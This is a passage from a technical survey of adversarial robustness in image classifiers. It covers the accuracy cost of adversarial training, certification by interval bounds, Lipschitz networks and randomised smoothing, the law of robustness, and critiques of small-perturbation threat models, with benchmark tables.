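| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 93.6%, 75.3% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 95.5%, 87.3% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 75.1%, 44.8% | 17.5 | 14.0 |
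| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 78.8%, 62.1% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The most robust model misclassifies about 640 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without an attack. Under AutoAttack, it misclassifies about 1,830 more and still classifies 7,528 correctly. Mądry and colleagues' network would have classified about 4,600 correctly under 20-step PGD, a weaker attack.

The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.5 points is probably too high. For 94 models, Bunzel could not find the clean accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same design, so used that of a related one. The most robust CIFAR-100 model is listed as 20.21 points less accurate than its substitute, which implies an accuracy of 95.34% for the substitute. *VanillaBench* lists exactly that accuracy for the same network on CIFAR-10, but a similar ordinary network reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The average of 14.0 points for exact matches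 avoids this problem but covers only ten models.

The comparison also uses published accuracies, so differences in training methods and the amount of data affect the results. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ group used extra training data. If that data raised their clean accuracy, adversarial training reduces clean accuracy by more than the table shows.

The averages include many old models, and newer ones lose less accuracy. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, which is 2.4 points below that of a smaller, ordinarily trained network of the same family and 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier of any design.

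The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may miss later progress. Two papers from 2026 pursue more limited goals. Pan's method reaches 50.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, well below the leaderboard's best, but uses a small network and one-step training, which takes little compute. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) adds a new final stage to existing robust models and reports higher robust accuracy after brief retraining.

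### Why robustness costs accuracy

One explanation is that some features help with clean inputs but are easy to attack. Suppose each input has one strong feature, equal to 1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time, and 3,000 weak features. Each weak feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.06 for one label and −0.06 for the other. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the average of all 3,000 gives the right label 99.95% of the time.

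An attacker with ε = 0.12 can shift every weak feature to the distribution it would have under the other label. The average of the weak features is then wrong 99.95% of the time, while the strong feature barely changes. A weight of size |w| on a weak feature adds 0.06|w| to the correct label's score on average, and the attack subtracts 0.12|w|. With enough data, adversarial training therefore produces a linear model that gives the weak features no weight and has 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs.

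Every other classifier faces this trade-off, however much data it is trained on. Suppose a classifier makes errors on only 1% of clean inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of them, so in at least four out of five of these cases the classifier must follow the weak features. An attacked input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like one of these cases with the opposite label, so the classifier again follows the weak features, which are now wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, for the general claim that the trade-off is inherent.

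A second explanation is a shortage of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied two classes whose inputs are normally distributed around opposite centres. A linear classifier can learn this task from a single example, using that example multiplied by its label as its weights. But to withstand changes of a fixed size ε in d dimensions, any learning method needs ε²√d examples, up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

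With 3,072 dimensions, centres whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, and noise with a standard deviation of 4.5, a classifier built from one example is 99.5% accurate on clean inputs. Its robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 is only about 58%. Averaging four examples raises robust accuracy above 99%. Clean and robust accuracy do not conflict here, since a classifier built from enough data achieves both.

Experiments on real images give some support to this explanation. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 that resisted attacks on nearly all of its training images but only 47% of the test images, although its clean test accuracy was 87%. On a set of photographed house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did. The amount of data needed also depends on the kind of image. Handwritten digits are almost purely black and white, so rounding each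 pixel to black or white removes most small changes. This greatly reduced the number of examples needed.

Wang attributes part of the problem to the network's final layer, which usually computes a weighted sum of the network's internal features for each class. Wang replaced it with a rule that picks the class whose average features are closest to the input's. Without adversarial training, the new classifier withstood small input changes that made the standard one fail. The nearest-average rule responds less to any shift in the features, which protects it from attacks but also makes it worse at separating similar classes, so it loses accuracy on harder data sets.

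Wang's full defence combines the two kinds of final layer and includes a step that blocks gradients, so Wang attacks it through substitute models that have usable gradients. This is much better than relying on PGD alone, but the robust accuracy it gives is still an upper limit, because a better substitute might lower it.

Whether robustness must reduce accuracy depends partly on how robustness is defined. The usual definition requires a classifier to give the same answer throughout the ball, even where the evidence for that answer has disappeared, as it does for the weak features above. Bunzel cites Pang and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that a different definition could reconcile robustness with accuracy. A change of 8/255 is hard to see in ordinary photographs, so people must rely on features that survive it. This suggests that a classifier could be both robust and fairly accurate, though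 it might still lose the last few points of accuracy that come from fragile features. Between 2017 and 2024, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost 30 points, while clean accuracy rose by six. Much of the early loss of accuracy was therefore due to the methods and data of the time, but these results do not show whether it can be eliminated.

### When every training example has changed slightly

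Adversarial training can also protect against an attacker who alters the training data by small amounts. Suppose the attacker moves every training input by at most ε and leaves the labels correct. Filters and partition voting do not help, because no clean examples remain. But if x′ is the altered version of x, then x lies in the ball of radius ε around x′. The loss at x is therefore no higher than the highest loss in that ball. Averaging over all the examples gives

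average loss on the clean examples ≤ average worst-case loss around the altered examples.

The right-hand side is what adversarial training tries to minimise. Tao and co-authors made this argument in 2021.

In the example with 3,000 weak features, suppose the attacker shifts each weak feature in the training data by 0.12 towards the opposite label. Ordinary training then learns to associate every weak feature with the wrong label. The resulting model looks nearly perfect on the altered data but is right on fewer than 1% of clean inputs. Adversarial training with ε = 0.12 produces a model that ignores the weak features and is right on 95% of clean inputs, exactly as it would be without the alteration. Ordinary training on clean data would reach more than 99.9%, so adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs by about five percentage points when the training data has not been altered.

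The inequality holds for any model and any loss, but it is of little use if the worst-case loss stays high. Suppose one class always has the value 0 and the other 0.2. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can set every training example to 0.1, and then no method can learn to tell the classes apart. The argument also requires the true worst-case loss, while PGD finds only a lower estimate. A network that merely blocks the attack, like Pan's after the collapse, could have a low measured loss and still do badly on clean inputs.

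The guarantee does not cover larger changes to a few examples, as the regression slope of 51.8 showed. If the attacker can also change the inputs after training, the two distances add up. For the guarantee to cover changes of 8/255 in the training data and another 8/255 at test time, the model must be trained with a radius of 16/255, which would probably reduce clean accuracy by more than the losses in the table.

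## Proved limits on the effect of small input changes

Because attacks can miss harmful changes, accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, as *LiST* (2026) notes. A certificate proves that no input change within the perturbation radius can alter the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certificate at the stated radius, so it is a lower bound. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and of those 900, an attack succeeds on 300 and 450 have certificates. The true robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%.

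An exact method would settle the 150 images in between by encoding the network as a system of constraints and searching until it finds a harmful change or rules one out. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that this problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero. According to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, no exact method had by then handled more than about 100,000 neurons. Most certificates therefore come from conservative methods, which may fail to certify a safe prediction but never certify an unsafe one.

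### Passing intervals through a network

The simplest conservative method replaces every number in the network with a range. It starts with the range that each input can take under an ℓ∞ limit and works out the range of each neuron, layer by layer. Take a network with two inputs, two neurons and one score:

first neuron = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), second neuron = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), score = first − second.

A positive score means class A and a negative score means class B. For the input (0.6, 0.4), the neurons output 1.0 and 0.2, and the score is 0.8.

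With ε = 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The first neuron then lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and the second between 0 and 0.4. The score is at least 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so changing each input by up to 0.1 cannot alter the prediction.

With ε = 0.25, the same steps give a lower limit of 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2, so the method cannot certify the prediction, even though the prediction is safe. The first neuron falls to 0.5 only if x₁ is at its lowest, and the second rises to 0.7 only if x₁ is at its highest, so the two cannot happen together. When x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0, the score is 2x₂, which here never falls below 0.3. Intervals certify this input for radii below 0.2, but the smallest harmful change is 0.4.

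The intervals are too wide because the method treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently. Each further layer can add to the error. Developers can train a network so that a conservative method gives tighter bounds, but this may restrict what the network learns. Cohen and colleagues mention that many weights had shrunk to exactly zero in networks trained for a related method. They also report that, as of 2019, no layer-by-layer method had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet.

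### Networks with a limited rate of change

Another approach limits how fast the scores can change anywhere. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance ‖δ‖ never moves its output by more than L‖δ‖. If this holds for a classifier's list of scores, with both distances measured in ℓ2, its prediction cannot change within the radius

R = (top score − second-highest score)/(√2 · L).

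The factor √2 covers the most damaging case, in which the top score falls and a rival's score rises by the same amount.

A large lead is a poor measure of robustness if L is unknown. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a lead of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image but lost it within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same image, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.34.

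Computing L exactly is NP-hard, but the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on it. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1. In the two-neuron network, the first layer stretches every vector by √2 and the final subtraction stretches vectors by at most √2, so L is at most 2. With a single score, the certified radius is the score divided by this bound, or 0.8/2 = 0.4. Here, this equals the ℓ2 distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes.

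For deep networks, the product of the layers' bounds is usually far too high. Twenty layers that each stretch vectors by a factor of up to 1.5 have a combined bound of about 3,300, but the network usually stretches vectors much less than that because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Designers avoid this problem with orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector and so keep the product at 1. Brau and colleagues describe several ways to obtain them. A penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² pushes a weight matrix W towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. The formula W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp is the matrix exponential, gives an orthogonal matrix for any square matrix θ of free parameters. Another method restricts the optimiser to the set of orthogonal matrices.

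Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use such an optimiser to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Image networks usually combine neighbouring pixels with convolutions, but theirs shifts some of its features instead. They chose this because they prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, with or without a change of sign.

A low L is not enough by itself, because a network that gives every input the same scores has L = 0 and is useless. Training must also make the correct class lead by a large margin, for example by penalising every example where that lead is less than √2 · L · ε.

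Transformers, the networks behind most language models, are hard to certify in this way. Their attention layers multiply the input by weights computed from that same input, so there is no limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The limit on L must also hold everywhere, and sampling cannot establish that. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, add random noise to training images and penalise the network when the noise moves its internal representation too far. On MNIST, their best model kept 52.9% accuracy under a projected gradient descent attack at ε = 0.20, while the accuracy of the unconstrained models collapsed. They describe this robustness as empirical and not certified, because random noise can miss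 the direction of fastest change.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, whatever its internal structure. It adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. The noise in each input number is normal with standard deviation σ. Cohen and colleagues certify a prediction as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class, A.
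2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many the classifier assigns to A.
3. From this count, compute a lower limit p_A on the probability of A that holds with 99.9% confidence. Set p_B = 1 − p_A as an upper limit for any other class.
4. If p_A is above 1/2, return A and the radius R. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius, measured in ℓ2, is

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652 = 1.16.

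The proof considers the worst classifier that fits these probabilities. In the example, the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. An attacker moving the input in a given direction does best if all the wrong copies lie as far out as possible in that direction, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to it. This follows from an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result on the best way to tell two distributions apart. A flat boundary that cuts off 1% of the noise lies 2.326σ = 1.16 from the input. Moving the input towards the boundary raises the share of wrong copies, which reaches one half only when the input arrives at the boundary.

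Because such a classifier could exist, no larger radius follows from the probabilities alone. Smoothing is also, in effect, a Lipschitz method, because Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability changes at a rate of at most 1/σ, whatever the original classifier. Brau and colleagues derive the same radius from this bound.

The number of noisy copies limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit on p_A is 0.99993, and R is at most about 3.8σ. Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. In the 2019 experiments, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the pictures.

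More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 12% at a radius of 3 with σ = 1. Clean accuracy was 67% at the lower noise level and 44% at the higher one. The original classifier also has to be trained on noisy images, or it may fail to recognise them.

### Why ℓ∞ guarantees are hard in high dimensions

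Smoothing with normal noise certifies an ℓ2 ball, but many threat models set an ℓ∞ limit. A 224 by 224 colour image consists of 150,528 numbers. If each changes by 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is

(8/255) × √150,528 ≈ 12.2,

more than ten times the radius of 1.16 in the example. Conversely, an ℓ2 radius of 1.16 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 1.16/388 = 0.003. This is less than 1/255, the smallest step in brightness in an ordinary digital image.

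Converting an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius loses little when there are few dimensions. In the two-neuron network, the ℓ2 radius of 0.4 covers an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4/√2 = 0.28, more than the 0.2 that intervals could certify directly.

To certify a radius of 12.2 with p_A = 0.99, σ would have to be 5.2, although pixel values only range from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise, because averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels, for instance, reduces the noise by a factor of four. A classifier that can handle σ = 0.5 at 56 by 56 pixels could handle σ = 2 at 224 by 224, which raises the certified radius from 1.16 to 4.65. But the ℓ2 length of the ℓ∞ change also grows by a factor of four, from 3.0 to 12.2, so the certificate is too small by a factor of about 2.6 at both resolutions.

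This means only that the class probabilities cannot rule out a harmful ℓ∞ change, not that one exists. Other types of noise can certify regions of other shapes, but *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) also mentions a series of negative results about smoothing. Interval bounds handle ℓ∞ limits directly but become looser as the network gets deeper.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

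Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with BRONet, a Lipschitz network that Lai and co-authors published in 2025. All radii in the table are ℓ2. The CIFAR-10 models and the ImageNet version of BRONet used extra artificial images for training, while LipNeXt on ImageNet did not.

| Data set | ℓ2 radius | BRONet (clean, certified) | LipNeXt (clean, certified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 87.2%, 78.3% | 92.7%, 81.7% |
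| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 87.2%, 67.4% | 92.7%, 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 87.2%, 54.5% | 92.7%, 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 52.3%, 40.7% | 57.0%, 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | no result given | 41.0%, 22.4% |

On ImageNet, LipNeXt leads by only half a percentage point in certified accuracy at the smaller radius, although it has over 20 times as many parameters. It leads BRONet without the artificial images by 3.6 points.

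In 2019, smoothing already certified 37% of 500 ImageNet pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 1. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised the share certified at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56% by adding adversarial training. LipNeXt's advantage over smoothing is that its certificates need only one run of the network and do not depend on random samples.

The certified figures use different radii from the tested figures on the RobustBench leaderboard. For CIFAR-10, the most robust model on the leaderboard keeps 87.3% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Robust accuracy cannot fall as the radius shrinks, so that model should keep at least 87.3% against the same attacks at 0.42. LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 0.42 is 55.8%. Because the two figures come from different models, the gap of at least 31 points may reflect both imperfect proofs and the restrictions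 that certification places on a network. For ImageNet, the leaderboard uses an ℓ∞ limit, so its figures cannot be compared with the certified ones.

### What a certificate assumes

A certificate covers only the changes in its threat model. LipNeXt's certificates apply to input changes of limited ℓ2 length made after training. Corrupted training data requires a different kind of certificate, such as the one from partition voting.

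A certificate also shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that confidently mistakes a ship for a truck can receive a certificate for "truck". Certified accuracy excludes such cases because the testers know the correct labels, which users of the model usually don't. The ImageNet model certified at 36/255 misclassifies 43% of unaltered pictures.

The computer must also calculate the bound correctly. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and co-authors, who found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, a method for training Lipschitz networks. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks succeeded within that radius on an even larger share of the images.

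The power method, a common source of error, estimates a layer's largest stretching factor from below. If the estimate is 1% too low in each of 20 layers, the network's L is 18% too low and the certified radius is 22% too large. Methods that approach the true value from above avoid this. Rounding can cause similar errors. LipNeXt uses low-precision numbers to save computation, and Brau and colleagues note that its guarantee therefore depends on the arithmetic throughout training. With smoothing, each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so up to ten in 10,000 could be wrong on average.

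### Smoothness and model size

A Lipschitz network must fit its data while its output changes slowly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that this can take far more parameters than fitting the data alone. Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n examples with d input numbers each. Their law of robustness states that its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

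√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the labels contain random noise and that the model fits the training labels more closely than this noise should allow. It also assumes that the parameters are not extremely large and that the inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, which means that any slowly changing function has nearly the same value on almost all of them. Normal data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property.

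A model needs roughly n parameters to fit n labels, but with only that many, this law implies that L is at least of order √d. Keeping L constant takes about nd parameters. For MNIST, which has 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that is about 47 million parameters instead of 60,000.

The proof is easiest to follow when each label is randomly 1 or −1. Isoperimetry prevents a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L from equalling 1 on many inputs and −1 on many others, so at least one of the two values has probability at most about e^(−d/L²). The chance that the function matches all n labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This chance is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L².

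For such data, about nd parameters are also sufficient, because one can place a smooth bump of the right height at each training point, using d + 1 numbers per point. However, a large model is not automatically smooth. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites work on models with random, fixed features that remain non-robust at any size.

Researchers have extended the law to more networks and data distributions. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that a two-layer network with k neurons needs a Lipschitz constant of order √(n/k), however large its weights are. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved this up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear neurons. The law fails for three-layer networks with unlimited weights. Peter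 proved that the original rate also holds for some data with heavier tails, provided the model is not too large relative to n.

A classifier's Lipschitz constant L can be a misleading measure of robustness, because multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies L by 10 without changing any prediction. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) therefore use the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. They again find that a model needs about nd parameters to both fit noisy labels and keep this distance large.

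The factor d depends on isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a weaker limit of order √(n/p) for any data in a bounded region, so about n parameters might be enough for some data. They also proved that L must be at least of order n^(1/d) for a model of any size. For MNIST's 784 pixels, n^(1/d) is only 1.01, so this limit matters mainly for data with few dimensions or an enormous number of examples.

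### Testing the law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST but called the comparison highly speculative. Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so they used an effective dimension for d. If this is between 15 and 150, the predicted requirement is one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. The experiments used ℓ∞ attacks and test images, whereas the law concerns ℓ2 distance and training error.

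For ImageNet, they predicted that good robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, more than the 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. The prediction assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. They also cite an estimate of about 40, which would lower the prediction to about 0.6 billion parameters, within the range of those networks. Without a reliable estimate of the effective dimension, we cannot tell from the law whether the networks were too small.

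Researchers have also tested whether larger networks are more robust. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, suspected that earlier studies disagreed because of failed attacks. They trained networks of ten sizes for each design, attacked them with projected gradient descent and AutoAttack, and checked for known kinds of attack failure. The larger networks were more robust. Von Berg and colleagues likewise found that the average distance to a change of prediction grew with network width on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

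In contrast, *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that removing parameters from the deeper layers of a CIFAR-10 network made it smoother and its predictions more stable. This is compatible with the law, which sets a minimum Lipschitz constant for each model size but does not imply that every larger network comes closer to it.

LipNeXt offers a more direct test because its Lipschitz constant stays at 1 as its size changes. On 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while quadrupling its depth from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%. On CIFAR-10 without artificial images, increasing the network from 64 million to 256 million parameters lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the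 drop to overfitting on a small data set. With artificial images, the larger network reached 54.9%.

The law concerns training error, and Bubeck and Sellke left open how it relates to robust accuracy on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proved part of this relationship. If a sufficiently smooth model fits noisy training labels too closely, its worst-case error on new data must exceed its worst-case error on the training data. A developer can avoid the law's requirement by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping helped robustness.

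## What a small-change bound leaves out

Adversarial training and certificates protect a model only against changes inside the perturbation ball. How much this protection is worth in practice depends on four premises:

1. Attackers make only small changes to an input that they did not choose.
2. The right answer is the same everywhere inside the ball.
3. A model that resists small changes in one norm also resists other kinds of change.
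4. The distance between two inputs reflects how much their meanings differ.

### Attackers with other options

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that the first premise fits almost no real attacker. They grouped attackers by what each one can submit to a system.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| The original with a change nobody can notice | No convincing example found |
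| Any version that keeps the content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or refilmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Anything that carries a certain payload | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

People watching a pirated match do not mind a visible border around the picture. Spammers often draw an image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. Papers on adversarial examples often mention an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier and always works.

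The ball also excludes many changes that hardly matter to a person. Moving a black-and-white drawing sideways by one pixel changes some pixel values along its edges by up to 1, more than 30 times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. A sticker covering 5 by 5 pixels of a small colour image can change 75 values by up to 1 each, which gives an ℓ2 distance of up to 8.7. The usual ℓ2 limit is 0.5.

Gilmer and colleagues attacked a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to recognise handwritten digits. Nobody had yet broken it at its stated ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. They changed only background pixels, at least a few pixels away from the strokes, so the digits stayed readable. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a straight line at a random angle across the image, needed no knowledge of the network and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

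An attacker may not need to change anything. They can submit ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call a *test set attack*. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the *RobustBench* leaderboard misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, so this takes about 16 tries on average. It takes about 200 against the best ordinary classifier, which misclassifies about 0.5%. Adversarial training therefore makes this attack easier whenever it lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

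Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, dissented on this point and proposed weighing the two kinds of error by how often attackers will appear. Suppose that a share q of inputs comes from attackers who stay inside the ball. A model's overall accuracy is then

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%. If the best ordinary model has a clean accuracy of 99.5% and a robust accuracy of 0%, the robust model is more accurate overall once more than about 7% of inputs are attacked. Few systems face that many attacks, but an error under attack may do much more harm than an ordinary one.

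In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), including Goodfellow, accept that the ball is a poor match for real threats. They defend it as a minimal test because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly also fail against a realistic attacker. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) likewise call robustness within the ball a minimal requirement for security-critical uses.

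This reply works when the attacker can make every change in the ball and changes outside it, as someone who uploads an image file can. It is weaker for physical attacks. A person with a sticker cannot set each pixel value in a car's camera image, so a model could fail the test and still withstand every attack that person could carry out. The reply is also a better argument for testing models this way than for training them to pass the test, because that training lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

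Carlini and colleagues give another reason for worst-case tests, which doesn't depend on attackers. A system that fails once in a billion random trials has a 99.9% chance of passing a million of them, so random testing can hardly distinguish it from a perfect system. A determined search that finds no failures is much stronger evidence that the system is reliable.

### When the right answer changes inside the ball

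Robust accuracy counts any change of answer within the ball as an error. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied the opposite error, in which a small change alters what the image shows but the model keeps its old answer. They call such an image an *invariance adversarial example*.

The researchers looked for these images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, an algorithm found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then used that training image as a guide for altering the test image within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit.

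| Limit on the change | Made by | Images that people gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed (26 on average, of 784) | Algorithm | 55% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
| ℓ∞ radius 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The labels were reliable, since all the people who saw them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

Tramèr and colleagues then compared networks with people on the images whose meaning had changed. At radius 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label for 33% of the algorithm's images, while a network adversarially trained at that radius gave it for none. These percentages come from a small number of images, but every robust model tested gave the new label less often than the ordinary network.

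One model had a certificate guaranteeing that its label for 87% of test images would not change under any alteration within radius 0.4. On 100 images that an algorithm had altered within this radius, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, as the certificate would suggest. The proof was correct, but the alterations had often made the original label wrong, so the model agreed with people on only 63% of these images and on only 12% of the images altered by hand.

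Mangal and colleagues state the missing assumption in a theorem. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under attack if inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart and the true label stays constant within ε of every input. They consider this realistic because images from different classes are far apart in common data sets. The MNIST experiment shows that this separation is not enough, because the space between the images in a data set can contain readable digits that the data set doesn't include.

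A model can score well on robust accuracy while being too insensitive to changes that alter the true class. In a simplified version of an example from Tramèr and colleagues, the true class is the sign of one feature, which equals 0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, which equals 1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the class in general but matches it 95% of the time in a tidied-up data set. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.99 makes the model ignore the first feature, because an attacker can reverse its sign. The model relies on the second feature instead and reaches 95% robust accuracy on the data set. But if the first feature moves from 0.5 to −0.1, the true class changes and the model's answer stays the same. In MNIST, a counterpart to the second feature may be the number of bright pixels, which helps to identify an 8 in that data set but probably not in handwriting generally.

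The radii in the experiment are ten or more times the usual 8/255 for colour images. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and in which a change of 16/255 made an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain. The usual radii of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet are about a third and a quarter of these values, so the premise probably holds for most images at those settings. A small radius may not avoid the problem completely, because on MNIST even networks trained at radii below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did on the altered images.

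The ℓ2 norm is more troublesome because it allows a large change in one place. In one ImageNet picture, an ℓ2 change of 19 was enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple. A change of the same size could alter every number in a patch of 36 by 36 pixels by 0.3, or add faint noise that alters every number in the whole picture by 0.05. A classifier should notice the pineapple and ignore the noise, but no ℓ2 radius separates them.

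A better distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task itself. Under a perfect distance, every input would be closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. One could then store a single example of each class, give each new input the label of the nearest example, and never make a mistake.

Mangal and colleagues defend the ball by citing a similar difficulty. Nobody can write down what makes two images look alike, so a certificate needs some cruder measure. A second network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose radii more carefully, and that the approach may never protect against arbitrary adversarial examples. They also tried rotating and shifting images during adversarial training. The resulting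 models agreed with people more often, though those trained at large radii still did worse than an ordinary network.

### Other norms, other attacks and fog

Each norm allows some changes that the others forbid, so training against changes in one norm may not help against changes in another. Gilmer and colleagues report that the MNIST network that withstood ℓ∞ attacks at 0.3 was vulnerable to small changes in other norms. Under the rules Carlini and colleagues propose, this vulnerability does not count as a break of the defence, which was never claimed to resist such changes, but it does limit the defence's usefulness.

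An attacker who can choose the type of change will choose one that works. Suppose a model withstands ℓ∞ attacks on 70% of images, ℓ2 attacks on 60% and ℓ1 attacks on 20%. Its average robust accuracy is 50%, but it withstands all three on at most 20% of images, and possibly on none. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) ran this kind of test on leading CIFAR-10 models and found that average robustness was 23.5 percentage points higher than worst-case robustness.

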